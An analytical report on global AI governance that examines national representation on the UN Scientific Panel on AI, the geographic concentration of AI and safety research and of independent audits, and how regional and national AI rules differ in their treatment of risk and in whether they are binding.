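The UN Scientific Panel is a better test of the representation ratio than a membership list because it has a fixed number of seats, far fewer than the number of countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists the nationalities of the panel's 40 members, who will serve until February 2029. They come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 have one.

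China's two seats are 5% of the total, and it has about 17.2% of the world's people, so:

China's ratio = 5 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 0.29

The United States has the same number of seats and about 4.2% of the world's people, which gives a ratio of 1.2. The next table gives the ratio for the other countries and shows how many of the 40 seats each country would have if seats were proportional to population.

| Country | Share of world population | Seats | Seats in proportion to population | Ratio |
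|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 1 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| China | 17.2% | 2 | 6.9 | 0.29 |
| United States | 4.2% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Indonesia | 3.5% | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 3.1% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Bangladesh | 2.1% | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Japan | 1.5% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Philippines | 1.4% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Vietnam | 1.2% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0.7% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0.07% | 1 | 0.03 | about 35 |

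The seven populous Asian countries together have 46% of the world's people and five of the 40 seats, so their share of seats is 0.27 times their share of population. Most of the gap comes from India, which is about six seats short of a proportional share, and China, which is about five short. The other five countries have two seats and would have between four and five if seats were proportional to population.

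A ratio of zero can mean different things. One seat on a 40-member panel corresponds to about 206 million people. Indonesia has no seat, though its population is well over that number and a proportional system would certainly give it one. Vietnam has no seat either, but its population is only about half that number, so its absence could be due to rounding. Saint Kitts and Nevis has one panel member and fewer than 50,000 people, which gives it a ratio above 4,000, as misleading as Iceland's in the General Assembly. For small countries, the number of missing or extra seats is more useful than the ratio.

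India and China would together need 14 of the panel's 40 seats to match their share of world population (a ratio of 1), leaving 26 for the other 191 countries. No country currently has more than two members, and even with two, India's ratio would be only 0.28. A panel that spreads its seats over many countries will therefore always look unfair to the two largest. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for including Burkina Faso and Cabo Verde, which a population rule would exclude.

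Grouping countries by region avoids most of the rounding problem:

| UN regional group | Party to none of the seven initiatives, 2024 | Panel seats, 2026 | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 8 | 18.8% | 1.1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 | 10 | 57.6% | 0.4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 4 | 8.1% | 1.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 3 | 4.0% | 1.9 |
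| Western Europe and Others | 0 of 29 | 15 | 11.5% | 3.3 |

Africa had the highest share of absentees in 2024, and it holds slightly more seats on the panel than its share by population. The Asia-Pacific group holds less than half of its share by population, while the Western group's 15 seats are more than three times its share.

The regions rank differently when their share of the panel's seats is compared with their share of countries instead of people. African countries make up 28% of the UN's members and hold 20% of the seats, a ratio of 0.7. The ratio is 0.9 for the Asia-Pacific group and just under 0.6, the lowest, for Latin America and the Caribbean. A small Caribbean state could therefore cite the ratio by country to complain about the panel, and India could cite the ratio by population. The Western group is well ahead on both measures, with a ratio of 2.5 by country.

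Population is also an odd standard for a scientific body, because the panel's members are chosen for their expertise, which is unevenly spread across countries. Comparing seats with each country's number of AI researchers instead would probably increase China's deficit and reduce those of Indonesia and Bangladesh.

### What lies behind a seat

The panel's members do not represent governments. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they serve in their personal capacity and that the UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates. India's member, Balaraman Ravindran, heads a department at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and has no duty to defend New Delhi's positions. A ratio for the panel therefore measures its members' nationalities, not which governments take part in the assessment.

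Nationality is also a weak guide to where a member works. The Finnish member, Anna Korhonen, directs a research centre at the University of Cambridge, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The French member, Joelle Barral, works for Google DeepMind, and the Ethiopian member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is a scientist at a Microsoft research lab, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. If seats were counted by employer, these last two would go to American technology companies instead of France and Ethiopia.

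This matters more for poorer countries, because many of their researchers leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. An expert who has emigrated may still know her home country's languages and institutions well, so her seat can still benefit that country, but it does less to build up a university or ministry there.

Governments can have equal seats in an international body but unequal control over its agenda. Each WAICO member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, that is 26 votes, and China has no veto. But Sytnik points out that equal votes do not give members an equal role in preparing decisions. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and records who has joined. The agreement calls for regional balance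 in choosing the council's chair but sets no rotation. It also allows voluntary payments from states, companies and individuals, and does not limit any one donor's share. Whoever staffs the secretariat and pays for its projects will probably shape what the council votes on.

Membership lists also don't show how committed each country is. Pakistan and Vietnam are both founding members of WAICO, but Pakistan sent its deputy prime minister to sign the agreement, while the acting head of Vietnam's embassy in Beijing signed two weeks later. The difference in rank may only reflect ministers' schedules, but researchers would need this kind of information to judge whether a country treats membership as a priority or a courtesy.

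The subjects a forum takes up are an indirect sign of who has a voice in it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence observed that major initiatives rarely covered some topics that matter to particular regions, such as the governance of training data, access to computing power, help in building AI capacity, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in armed conflict. It attributed these gaps to underrepresentation.

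That reading is plausible, but the topics were rare even though India was party to four of the seven initiatives and Indonesia to three. The two countries may have had little say over the agenda. They may also have preferred to raise these subjects at the UN, where they could count on more allies, or the hosts may have kept the agenda narrow for everyone. Telling these explanations apart would require case histories of the negotiations.

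## Who produces the research and the evaluations

A government with a seat in an AI forum still needs experts who can judge what a model does and whether a system works for its own people. Most counts of papers, models, researchers and data centres put the United States or China well ahead of everyone else. Each count has gaps, several of which probably hide work done in poorer countries.

### Papers, models and data centres

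The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, has the widest set of counts. Its figures for papers cover about 258,000 English-language AI publications from 2024 and come from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. A country gets one credit for each paper that lists one of its institutions. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.2% of the total and Sub-Saharan Africa 0.8%.

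| Count | United States | China | India | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 7.6% | Papers not in English; 39% of the total has no known country |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | None listed | Models that the curators do not consider notable |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | Not covered | 50,460 | China and all of Africa |
| Data centres, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 153 | Size, computing power, and whether they run AI |

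The papers with no known country make small producers' shares hard to estimate. Excluding them raises Sub-Saharan Africa's share only to 1.3%, but this estimate assumes that African papers are missing affiliations no more often than others. The region has about 15% of the world's people, and its share of papers would match that only if more than a third of the unattributed papers were African, which is very unlikely.

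Missing affiliations also distort trends. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave China 23.2% of publications, a figure that seems to come from an earlier edition of the Index. The chapter in the 2026 edition has 17.8%. A fall of that size would more likely reflect papers moving into the "unknown" group than a sharp drop in Chinese research.

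Publication counts also depend on which languages they cover. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used to count papers in both English and Chinese, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence*. CSET's newer series covers only papers with an English title or abstract, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026). Anyone who joins the two series could mistake this change of method for a change in Chinese output. Neither series includes papers written only in Indonesian or Portuguese.

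In *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, Poleg finds that Chinese institutions appeared on about twice as many indexed AI papers as American ones in 2025, but he warns that this measures neither quality nor impact. The United States was slightly ahead among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, of which 46 had American authors, 41 Chinese, six Singaporean and four Indian.

AI models come from far fewer places than papers do. Stanford HAI counts notable models using a list from the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for technical advances, historical importance or high citations. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. With the American and Chinese models, these account for at most 89 of the year's 95, so a few may come from elsewhere. Companies working alone built 87 of the 95, and universities working alone built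 one. The divide is therefore also between a few companies and everyone else, including universities in rich countries.

The data-centre count is a weak guide to AI computing because a small server hall counts the same as a huge training site. Germany, for example, has more sites than China. Electricity use reflects size better, and the International Energy Agency estimates that it is highest in the United States, followed by China, Europe and the rest of Asia. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, but breaks that total down by chip designer, not by the country where the chips run.

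### Safety research

American institutions lead more clearly in AI safety than in AI research generally. *AI safety*, a data page from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, 21% of the world total. China had 6,772 (12%) and Germany 2,588 (5%). China's annual output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States.

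The American lead is larger among the most-cited tenth of articles. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, 44% of these had authors affiliated with American institutions, 18% with Chinese ones and 17% with European ones. The American figure was 58% in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*. The analysts call their numbers fuzzy estimates, and omitting articles without English titles or abstracts could understate China's share.

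These totals also depend heavily on what counts as safety research. The American figure implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide in six years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a count of only 2,328 safety papers, as classified by a language model, at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The second count is smaller partly because it covers only those conferences, but the two probably also define "safety" differently.

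### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments that cannot follow thousands of papers rely on summaries, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws its writers from a narrow set of institutions. The report lists 33 writers besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By affiliation, 11 work for American institutions, 11 for British ones, seven for institutions in Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and one for Concordia AI in Beijing. Two are independent, and one works for a small group, Telic Research. No writer lists a university or public body in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia, though some may come from those regions.

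The 24 senior advisers are slightly more varied, with two from Tsinghua University in Beijing and one each from universities in Brazil and Chile. The widest group is the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated. By UN regional group, the 29 countries are:

| UN regional group | Nominating countries |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 13 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 |
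| Africa | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 |

India, China, Indonesia and the Philippines nominated members of the review panel, but Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam and the United States did not. According to the UK government's July 2025 notice *International AI Safety Report*, nominees come from the countries it had invited to the Bletchley summit. The UK's 2023 invitations therefore still determine which governments can nominate reviewers.

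The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. This protects the science from diplomatic interference, but it also means that Kenya's nominee could point out a gap without being able to insist that the writers fill it. Outside reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia, the Indian industry body NASSCOM and the Kenyan company Qhala. They widened the range of comments further, but the writers still controlled the text.

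The choice of topics matters as much as the wording. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. After consultation, the team narrowed the scope for 2026 and left such broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN Scientific Panel's.

### Audits of systems already in use

Testing frontier models doesn't show whether a welfare ministry's software treats families fairly. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), a working draft from July, found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of this kind of software from the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for the Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of an auditing company.

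They define an audit as a structured, independent evaluation of a specific system, in use or close to it, that examines its training data, behaviour or impacts and documents the findings. They exclude journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and national readiness studies. They count both second-party audits, which a client commissions from an outside auditor, and third-party audits, which outsiders conduct on their own account. The boundary between the two is loose, since they describe their audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital system, as second-party in one place and third-party in another.

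The total depends on how one adds up the cases. The paper names six published audits:

- Robot Laura, which predicts whether patients will deteriorate
- a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy in Salta, Argentina, audited by a University of Buenos Aires laboratory
- Buenos Aires' facial-recognition system, which experts examined on a court's orders
- three academic studies in India of commercial face- and speech-recognition services

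Eticas also completed two audits that its clients never released, and the paper describes three analyses by civil-society groups in Colombia and India, which brings the total to 11. The total exceeds 20 if each of the dozen or more assessments by Chile's GobLab and the 13 that Eticas did for Germany's development agency GIZ counts separately, but according to the paper, neither set qualifies as audits.

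The paper found no audits in South Asia outside India, and no fully published audits in Southeast Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa or the Caribbean. The Indian studies tested commercially available services, not state-run systems. The paper does not list its search terms, databases or languages, so it could easily have missed an audit published in Vietnamese or Bahasa Indonesia.

The paper compares this handful of audits with the 524 firms that a 2024 British government study identified as suppliers of AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. Only 84 of the firms specialise in it. The comparison shows that Britain has an industry and most of the Global South doesn't, but a fair test would compare published audits in both places, and the paper has no such figure for Britain. The number could be low even in rich places, since the paper reports that fewer than 5%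 of employers covered by New York City's law on hiring algorithms published the audit it requires.

The unreleased audits show what kind of information can stay hidden. One examined a Latin American government's model that scores 3.9 million children for risk each month. The developers reported an area under the curve of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. This score measures how well a model ranks people, and it can be high even for a model that misses many cases when almost everyone is at low risk. The model predicts whether the state will separate a child from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. It identified 73% of those cases.

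By a rough calculation from these figures, about 300 of every 100,000 children would be separated, and the model would catch 219 of them and miss 81. The system flags the highest-scoring 5%, or 5,000 children, so only about 4% of flagged children would be separated. The model also scores 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers left that age group out of its training. The client received the audit in March 2020, but outsiders could not read its findings until 2026.

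### Funding or capacity

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce because of a lack of funding and demand, not of skill. Their own audits were small and cheap, and the teams behind the thirteen GIZ projects willingly shared code and data. Each audit happened only because a development bank or agency chose to pay for it. As far as they know, no major funder requires independent evaluation, so auditors have no steady work and few people take up the profession. They want funders to require evaluation and publication as conditions of every grant. They cite as precedents American securities law, which created a large financial-audit profession in the 1930s, and World Bank rules that did the same for environmental assessment.

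Singapore's experience suggests that skilled people are not enough to produce fully published audits. The country has 109.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, the second-highest density in Stanford HAI's data, and a government safety institute. Yet one study found no fully published audit anywhere in Southeast Asia.

The evidence that audits are cheap comes from an experienced foreign team. The paper acknowledges that the work is inexpensive for this team because several hundred earlier audits and assessments taught them where to look. That experience is a form of capacity that a new auditor in Dhaka doesn't have. Most of the audits and analyses by other groups come from Argentina, Chile, Colombia and India, which have universities or advocacy groups able to do them. The paper later calls state capacity "the binding constraint", which is consistent with its claim that audits are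 cheap only if money can produce an audit that a weak ministry still can't act on.

Access is a separate obstacle. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in Telangana, India, because it was denied access to the system. The two unreleased audits had been funded and finished, so the proposal calls for contracts that commit in advance to publishing the findings. A stronger test of the theory would follow a funder that began to require audits and check whether more local auditors appeared in the countries it supports than in similar ones. The precedents cited for the theory all come from fields other than AI.

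The authors also have an interest in the answer. Much of the record they count is their own, their company sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the auditors' professional association. They disclose all of this. Their conclusion that funders should pay for more audits may still be right, but an independent count would be more persuasive.

The paper also weakens its criticism of AI safety institutes by wrongly describing the International AI Safety Report as the first report of the institutes' international network. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps run its secretariat. The paper cites the 2025 edition as evidence that the network ignores systems already in use, but the network didn't produce that edition, which did cover bias and privacy.

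### Migration and the cost of computing

Emigration of researchers contributes to the gap, though it appears to have slowed. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate of 42% emigration among top-tier researchers. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. India still had the largest net loss of any country in the data in 2025, at 16.9 on a 12-month rolling average. If that is a monthly figure, India lost about 200 people over the year, or 0.4% of its AI authors and inventors.

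The gap can be large even though this flow is small, because most past emigrants have not returned and India's 50,460 AI authors and inventors amount to only about 3.5 per 100,000 people. Zeki also identifies people by their published work, models and data, so a student who leaves Lahore for a doctorate before publishing anything may never be counted as a loss.

The price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips has fallen by more than 99% since 2006, but training frontier models has become more expensive because developers have increased the amount of computing they use even faster. Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 forecast that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. The Next Web, citing Stanford's figures, reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. With China this far behind, governments in South Asia and Africa are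 unlikely to catch up by spending alone.

Auditing an AI system takes much less computing than building a frontier model. The Robot Laura team worked from 2,874 hospital records, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Outside evaluators of frontier models face a different barrier, because developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. High computing costs are therefore a much better explanation for why most countries don't build frontier models than for why so few publish audits.

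Subsidised access can lower costs but create a new dependence. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million programme of grants, model credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect it to fund real services and public datasets. They also warn that many of these services will run on Anthropic's models and be judged by benchmarks Anthropic developed, and that nobody knows what they will cost once the credits run out.

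## What governance documents from different regions say

Written principles for AI are far more common than independent audits of AI systems. As of 2024, the database used in the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) held 734 AI policy initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations. Researchers first compared such documents by counting their principles, and later by scoring the institutions behind them. Most regions use similar language about AI, but they differ more in how they define risk and whether compliance is mandatory.

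### The first collections of guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments, universities and other bodies. American organisations had issued 20 of them, British ones 14, Japanese ones four, and Indian and Singaporean ones one each. None came from China, Africa or South America. The researchers found many of the guidelines through Google and included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so any guideline that existed only in Chinese or Spanish was excluded.

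*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), by a mostly Brazilian team, covers 200 documents from 37 countries. Even with Portuguese and Spanish added to the search, 132 came from Western Europe and North America, compared with 11 from China, seven from Latin America, and one each from India and Africa.

The count of one African document is probably too low, because much of Africa's rule-making takes other forms. Okolo and Raji report that about 38 of 55 African countries have data protection laws that cover personal data processed by automated means. Such a law can bind a lender that uses AI to score applicants, but a search for AI guidelines would miss it.

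Five principles each appeared in more than half of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The researchers also found that documents with the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it covered and how to put it into practice. For example, some documents assigned responsibility to developers and others to whole institutions or the industry.

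Corrêa and colleagues give examples of how governance documents differ on fairness and privacy. A paper by the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, ties fairness to economic opportunity for everyone, while the principles of New Zealand's AI Forum define it as AI systems not causing unjust harm. A government could meet the New Zealand definition by testing systems for bias, but the Internet Society's would require it to spend money on access. On their reading, a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards allowed AI to extract more information than people had consented to share, whereas an Indian discussion paper from the same year called for the public to learn enough about data collection to give real consent.

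Regional differences in the choice of principles were small by comparison. In the set of 200 documents, accountability was among the top five principles in Europe and North America but ranked sixth in Asia, where it appeared in 70% of documents. Avoiding harm and doing good ranked fifth there, at 74%. If the Asian percentages come from the 23 East Asian documents in the sample, the gap between the two is one document.

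These collections are also old. Organisations published 129 of the 200 documents between 2017 and 2019, before chatbots were in wide use, and only about 2% dealt mainly with long-term risks, so the collections are a poor guide to what governments now think about frontier AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tested a way of classifying more than 950 newer documents by the risks and industries they cover.

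The shared vocabulary has lasted, though. Natorski finds the same three ideas in texts from the UN, the OECD and the British AI summit: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed in 2025, also refers to AI's power to transform societies and its exponential pace. Such language is weak evidence of agreement on policy, because a government can endorse it without giving anything up.

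### Scoring fifteen instruments

Researchers have since turned from principles to institutions. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. In such a system, states can choose the forum that suits them. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) studied more than a hundred AI governance institutions. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), the study found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

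Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought that this work mapped how institutions relate but not what they value. In a draft from June 2026 they coded 15 prominent instruments and institutions from public documents, on these variables:

- **Entry:** the condition for joining, and breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal)
- **Formalisation:** 0 to 5, with a point for each of five features: a published charter, permanent staff, funding, a procedure for taking decisions and a clear list of members
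- **Development:** 0 to 2, for emphasis on closing the global gap in AI
- **Orientation:** emphasis (0, 0.5 or 1) on seven families of principles, five of which go into an index

The index is:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score means it leans towards rights and safety. The fifth column gives a corrected version of the index that is not in the paper. The next paragraphs explain the correction.

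| Instrument | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Orientation with averages | Development | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Universal | 1.00 | +2.0 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Universal | 1.00 | +1.5 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | 0.33 | +1.5 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
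| UNESCO Recommendation | Universal | 1.00 | +1.0 | 0 to 0.33 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Universal | 1.00 | 0.0 | −0.33 to 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.33 | 0.0 | −0.33 to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | 0.55 | −0.5 | −0.50 to −0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 | −0.67 to −0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Values | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.67 to −0.50 | 1 | 4 |
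| OECD principles | Capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.67 to −0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values | 0.25 | −1.0 | −0.67 to −0.50 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Values | 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.83 to −0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values | 0.40 | −1.5 | −0.83 to −0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 | −1.00 | 0 | 5 |

All eight Western-led instruments have negative scores, and six of them score zero for development. Guey and colleagues conclude that only China's own 2023 initiative already held WAICO's planned position, which is open to every state and centred on sovereignty and development.

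The index has a flaw, because it adds three terms and subtracts only two. It runs from −2 to +3, and a text with full emphasis on all five principles would score 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = +1, as though it favoured sovereignty and development. UNESCO's Recommendation has exactly that score. Averaging each side removes the tilt:

orientation with averages = (sovereignty + development + openness) ÷ 3 − (rights + safety) ÷ 2

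This version runs from −1 to +1, and a text that emphasizes all five principles equally scores 0. The EU AI Act's score can be recalculated exactly because its original −2.0 is the lowest possible, so the Act must have full marks for rights and safety and none for the other three principles. Its new score is 0 ÷ 3 − 2 ÷ 2 = −1.

The paper gives only total scores, so the other 14 corrected scores can be calculated only as ranges. Each corrected score, which uses averages, equals one-third of the published score minus one-sixth of the combined marks for rights and safety. Those combined marks can't exceed 2, so the ASEAN guide, which scored 0.0, has a corrected score between −0.33 and 0. It looks neutral in the original index but probably leans slightly towards rights and safety.

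The correction does not change the two ends of the table, and it slightly strengthens the paper's main finding because UNESCO's text moves towards the centre and away from WAICO. Other problems matter more. A text with nothing about rights or safety could score +2.0, but so could a text with full marks for safety and for all three principles on the other side. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance lists safety among its principles, so WAICO's +2.0 does not show that China ignored safety.

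The sample also mixes different types of document. The EU AI Act is a law that imposes duties on companies, while the African Union's text is a development strategy. Such a law would nearly always score low on development, even if the same government spent heavily on AI. The EU pays for computing and skills through other programmes, which the sample leaves out. Part of the gap between −2.0 and +1.5 therefore comes from comparing a law with a strategy, and it would be fairer to compare the African strategy with an EU strategy.

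Guey and colleagues chose cases so that each of four blocs would appear, which makes some clustering likely. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a second coder would give the same scores. Some of their codes are debatable. For example, they class the network of AI safety institutes as a group that screens members by values, although technical capability also affects who can contribute. WAICO's formalisation score of 1 is out of date, since the founding agreement of July 2026 set voting rules.

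### Four regional texts compared

Comparing the regional texts directly shows their differences better than a single score does. Okolo and Raji compare the ASEAN guide, the African Union strategy and the EU AI Act with the Santiago Declaration, which Latin American and Caribbean governments produced at a ministerial summit in Chile in October 2023.

| Text | Risk categories | Capacity | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
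| ASEAN guide (2024), voluntary | Three levels, by the human oversight a system needs: minimal, medium, high | Retraining workers, school curricula, research funding, investment in AI companies | Seven principles close to the OECD's, including human-centricity and accountability |
| African Union strategy (2024), non-binding | Four kinds of harm: environmental, system-level, structural, and to African values | Infrastructure, literacy, skills, research | Human rights, and African ideas such as Ubuntu, which stresses a person's ties to the community |
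| Santiago Declaration (2023), non-binding | None | Regional dialogue and cooperation | UNESCO's ten principles, human rights, indigenous knowledge |
| EU AI Act (2024), binding | Four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | Mostly in other EU programmes | Safety and fundamental rights |

Under the EU AI Act, software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first is a high-risk use, so its developer will have legal duties once that part of the law applies. A hospital that follows the ASEAN guide would estimate how likely and how severe an error could be and, if the risk was high, keep a person in control at all times. The African strategy doesn't assign risk levels, but a health ministry could use its categories to check whether the software discriminates between patients (a system-level risk), whether it puts staff out of work (a structural risk) and whether the data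 centre that runs it threatens the local water supply (an environmental risk). The Santiago Declaration offers principles but no method for classifying the software.

In their governance documents, the EU and ASEAN rank AI systems by how risky their use is, while the African Union sorts risks by type of harm. The African Union's categories cover damage from building and powering AI as well as from using it, which suits a continent where foreign-based companies have polluted land through mining and oil extraction. The categories are less useful for setting priorities, because a regulator with a small staff would still have to decide which systems to examine first.

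The EU and ASEAN scales also differ at their highest levels. The EU bans uses it considers unacceptable, while the ASEAN guide requires human control and has no category for prohibited uses. This makes the guide easier for ten very different governments to accept, but leaves it with no way to address systems that are dangerous even under human control.

The African strategy treats attacks on human rights and democracy, like misinformation, as a risk to African values. It puts rights and development on the same side, whereas the index places them at opposite ends of its values scale, so the strategy doesn't fit that scale well. The Santiago Declaration also combines human rights with development and regional priorities, but Guey and colleagues did not include it in their sample.

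Both the ASEAN guide and the African strategy cover capacity at length. The guide is more practical because it includes case studies and risk assessment templates that companies can adapt. Okolo and Raji, citing work by Keith and by Putra on Southeast Asia, expect gaps in wealth, AI readiness and commitment to democratic values to hinder the guide's use across ASEAN.

National bills can also differ from regional texts. The Santiago Declaration sets no risk levels, but bills in Chile and Mexico sort AI systems into risk levels, including an unacceptable one, as the EU does. Nigeria's main AI bill requires risk assessments without setting any levels.

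### Binding rules in twenty jurisdictions

National rules are a better test of commitment than regional declarations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in August, is the widest recent comparison of such rules. It defines AI middle powers as places that host no developer of frontier models but still influence how companies use and sell them. Its sample includes the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. The paper counts individual provisions, so one law can contribute several, and it records confirmed gaps as data.

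The researchers looked for rules in four areas: assessing severe risks before release, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, and 11 had some in all four. Only five had more than one provision in every area.

Only 22% of these provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, the category that includes frontier models. Most definitions are in guidance and strategies, where vague wording does little harm. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

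Existing regulators handle much of AI governance. Four in five of the bodies in the study received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and their powers usually cover companies that use or sell AI systems, not those that train the models. Bans on particular uses of AI are nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities. A government that bans only uses has to wait for someone to misuse a model before it can act.

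The 22% figure is low partly because Schwab and colleagues included national strategies, guidance and bills that had not passed, none of which can bind anyone. The figure also gives every provision equal weight, so a country with one strict law and nine pages of advice could look weaker than a country with two trivial laws. The finding about developers is more robust because it depends on whether any such duty exists, not on the number of other provisions. That finding may change, since Schwab and colleagues say Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

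Other countries' lack of such duties would matter less if the EU's rules protected everyone. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether they do. The EU's data protection law spread partly because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues attribute to Christoph the argument that an AI company can instead sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk documentation. Iradukunda argues, by contrast, that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would in practice follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different duties. A Kenyan user might benefit from a safety test that the EU code led a developer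 to run, but never see the documents that explain the results.

### Enforcement

Comparing texts can show which powers a regulator lacks, but not whether it uses the ones it has. Critics of Kenya's 2023 bill on robotics and AI could identify weak enforcement mechanisms from the draft alone. Nigeria's bill contains penalties, but its wording doesn't show whether an agency would have the staff to investigate a foreign company or the political backing to fine it.

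The EU AI Act has the highest formalisation score of the 15 instruments, five out of five, but the score is based on the law's text and does not measure enforcement. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, points to repeated delays in putting the Act into effect and considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

The text of an agreement also does not reliably show who shaped it. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. A reader who coded the convention's principles would find human rights and democracy, which many African governments also endorse, and could easily assume that African governments had helped write it.

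Evidence of compliance has to come from inspections, fines, court cases and company records. Few audits have been published under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which suggests that legally binding rules don't guarantee compliance even in rich places.

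## What governments, experts and publics ask for

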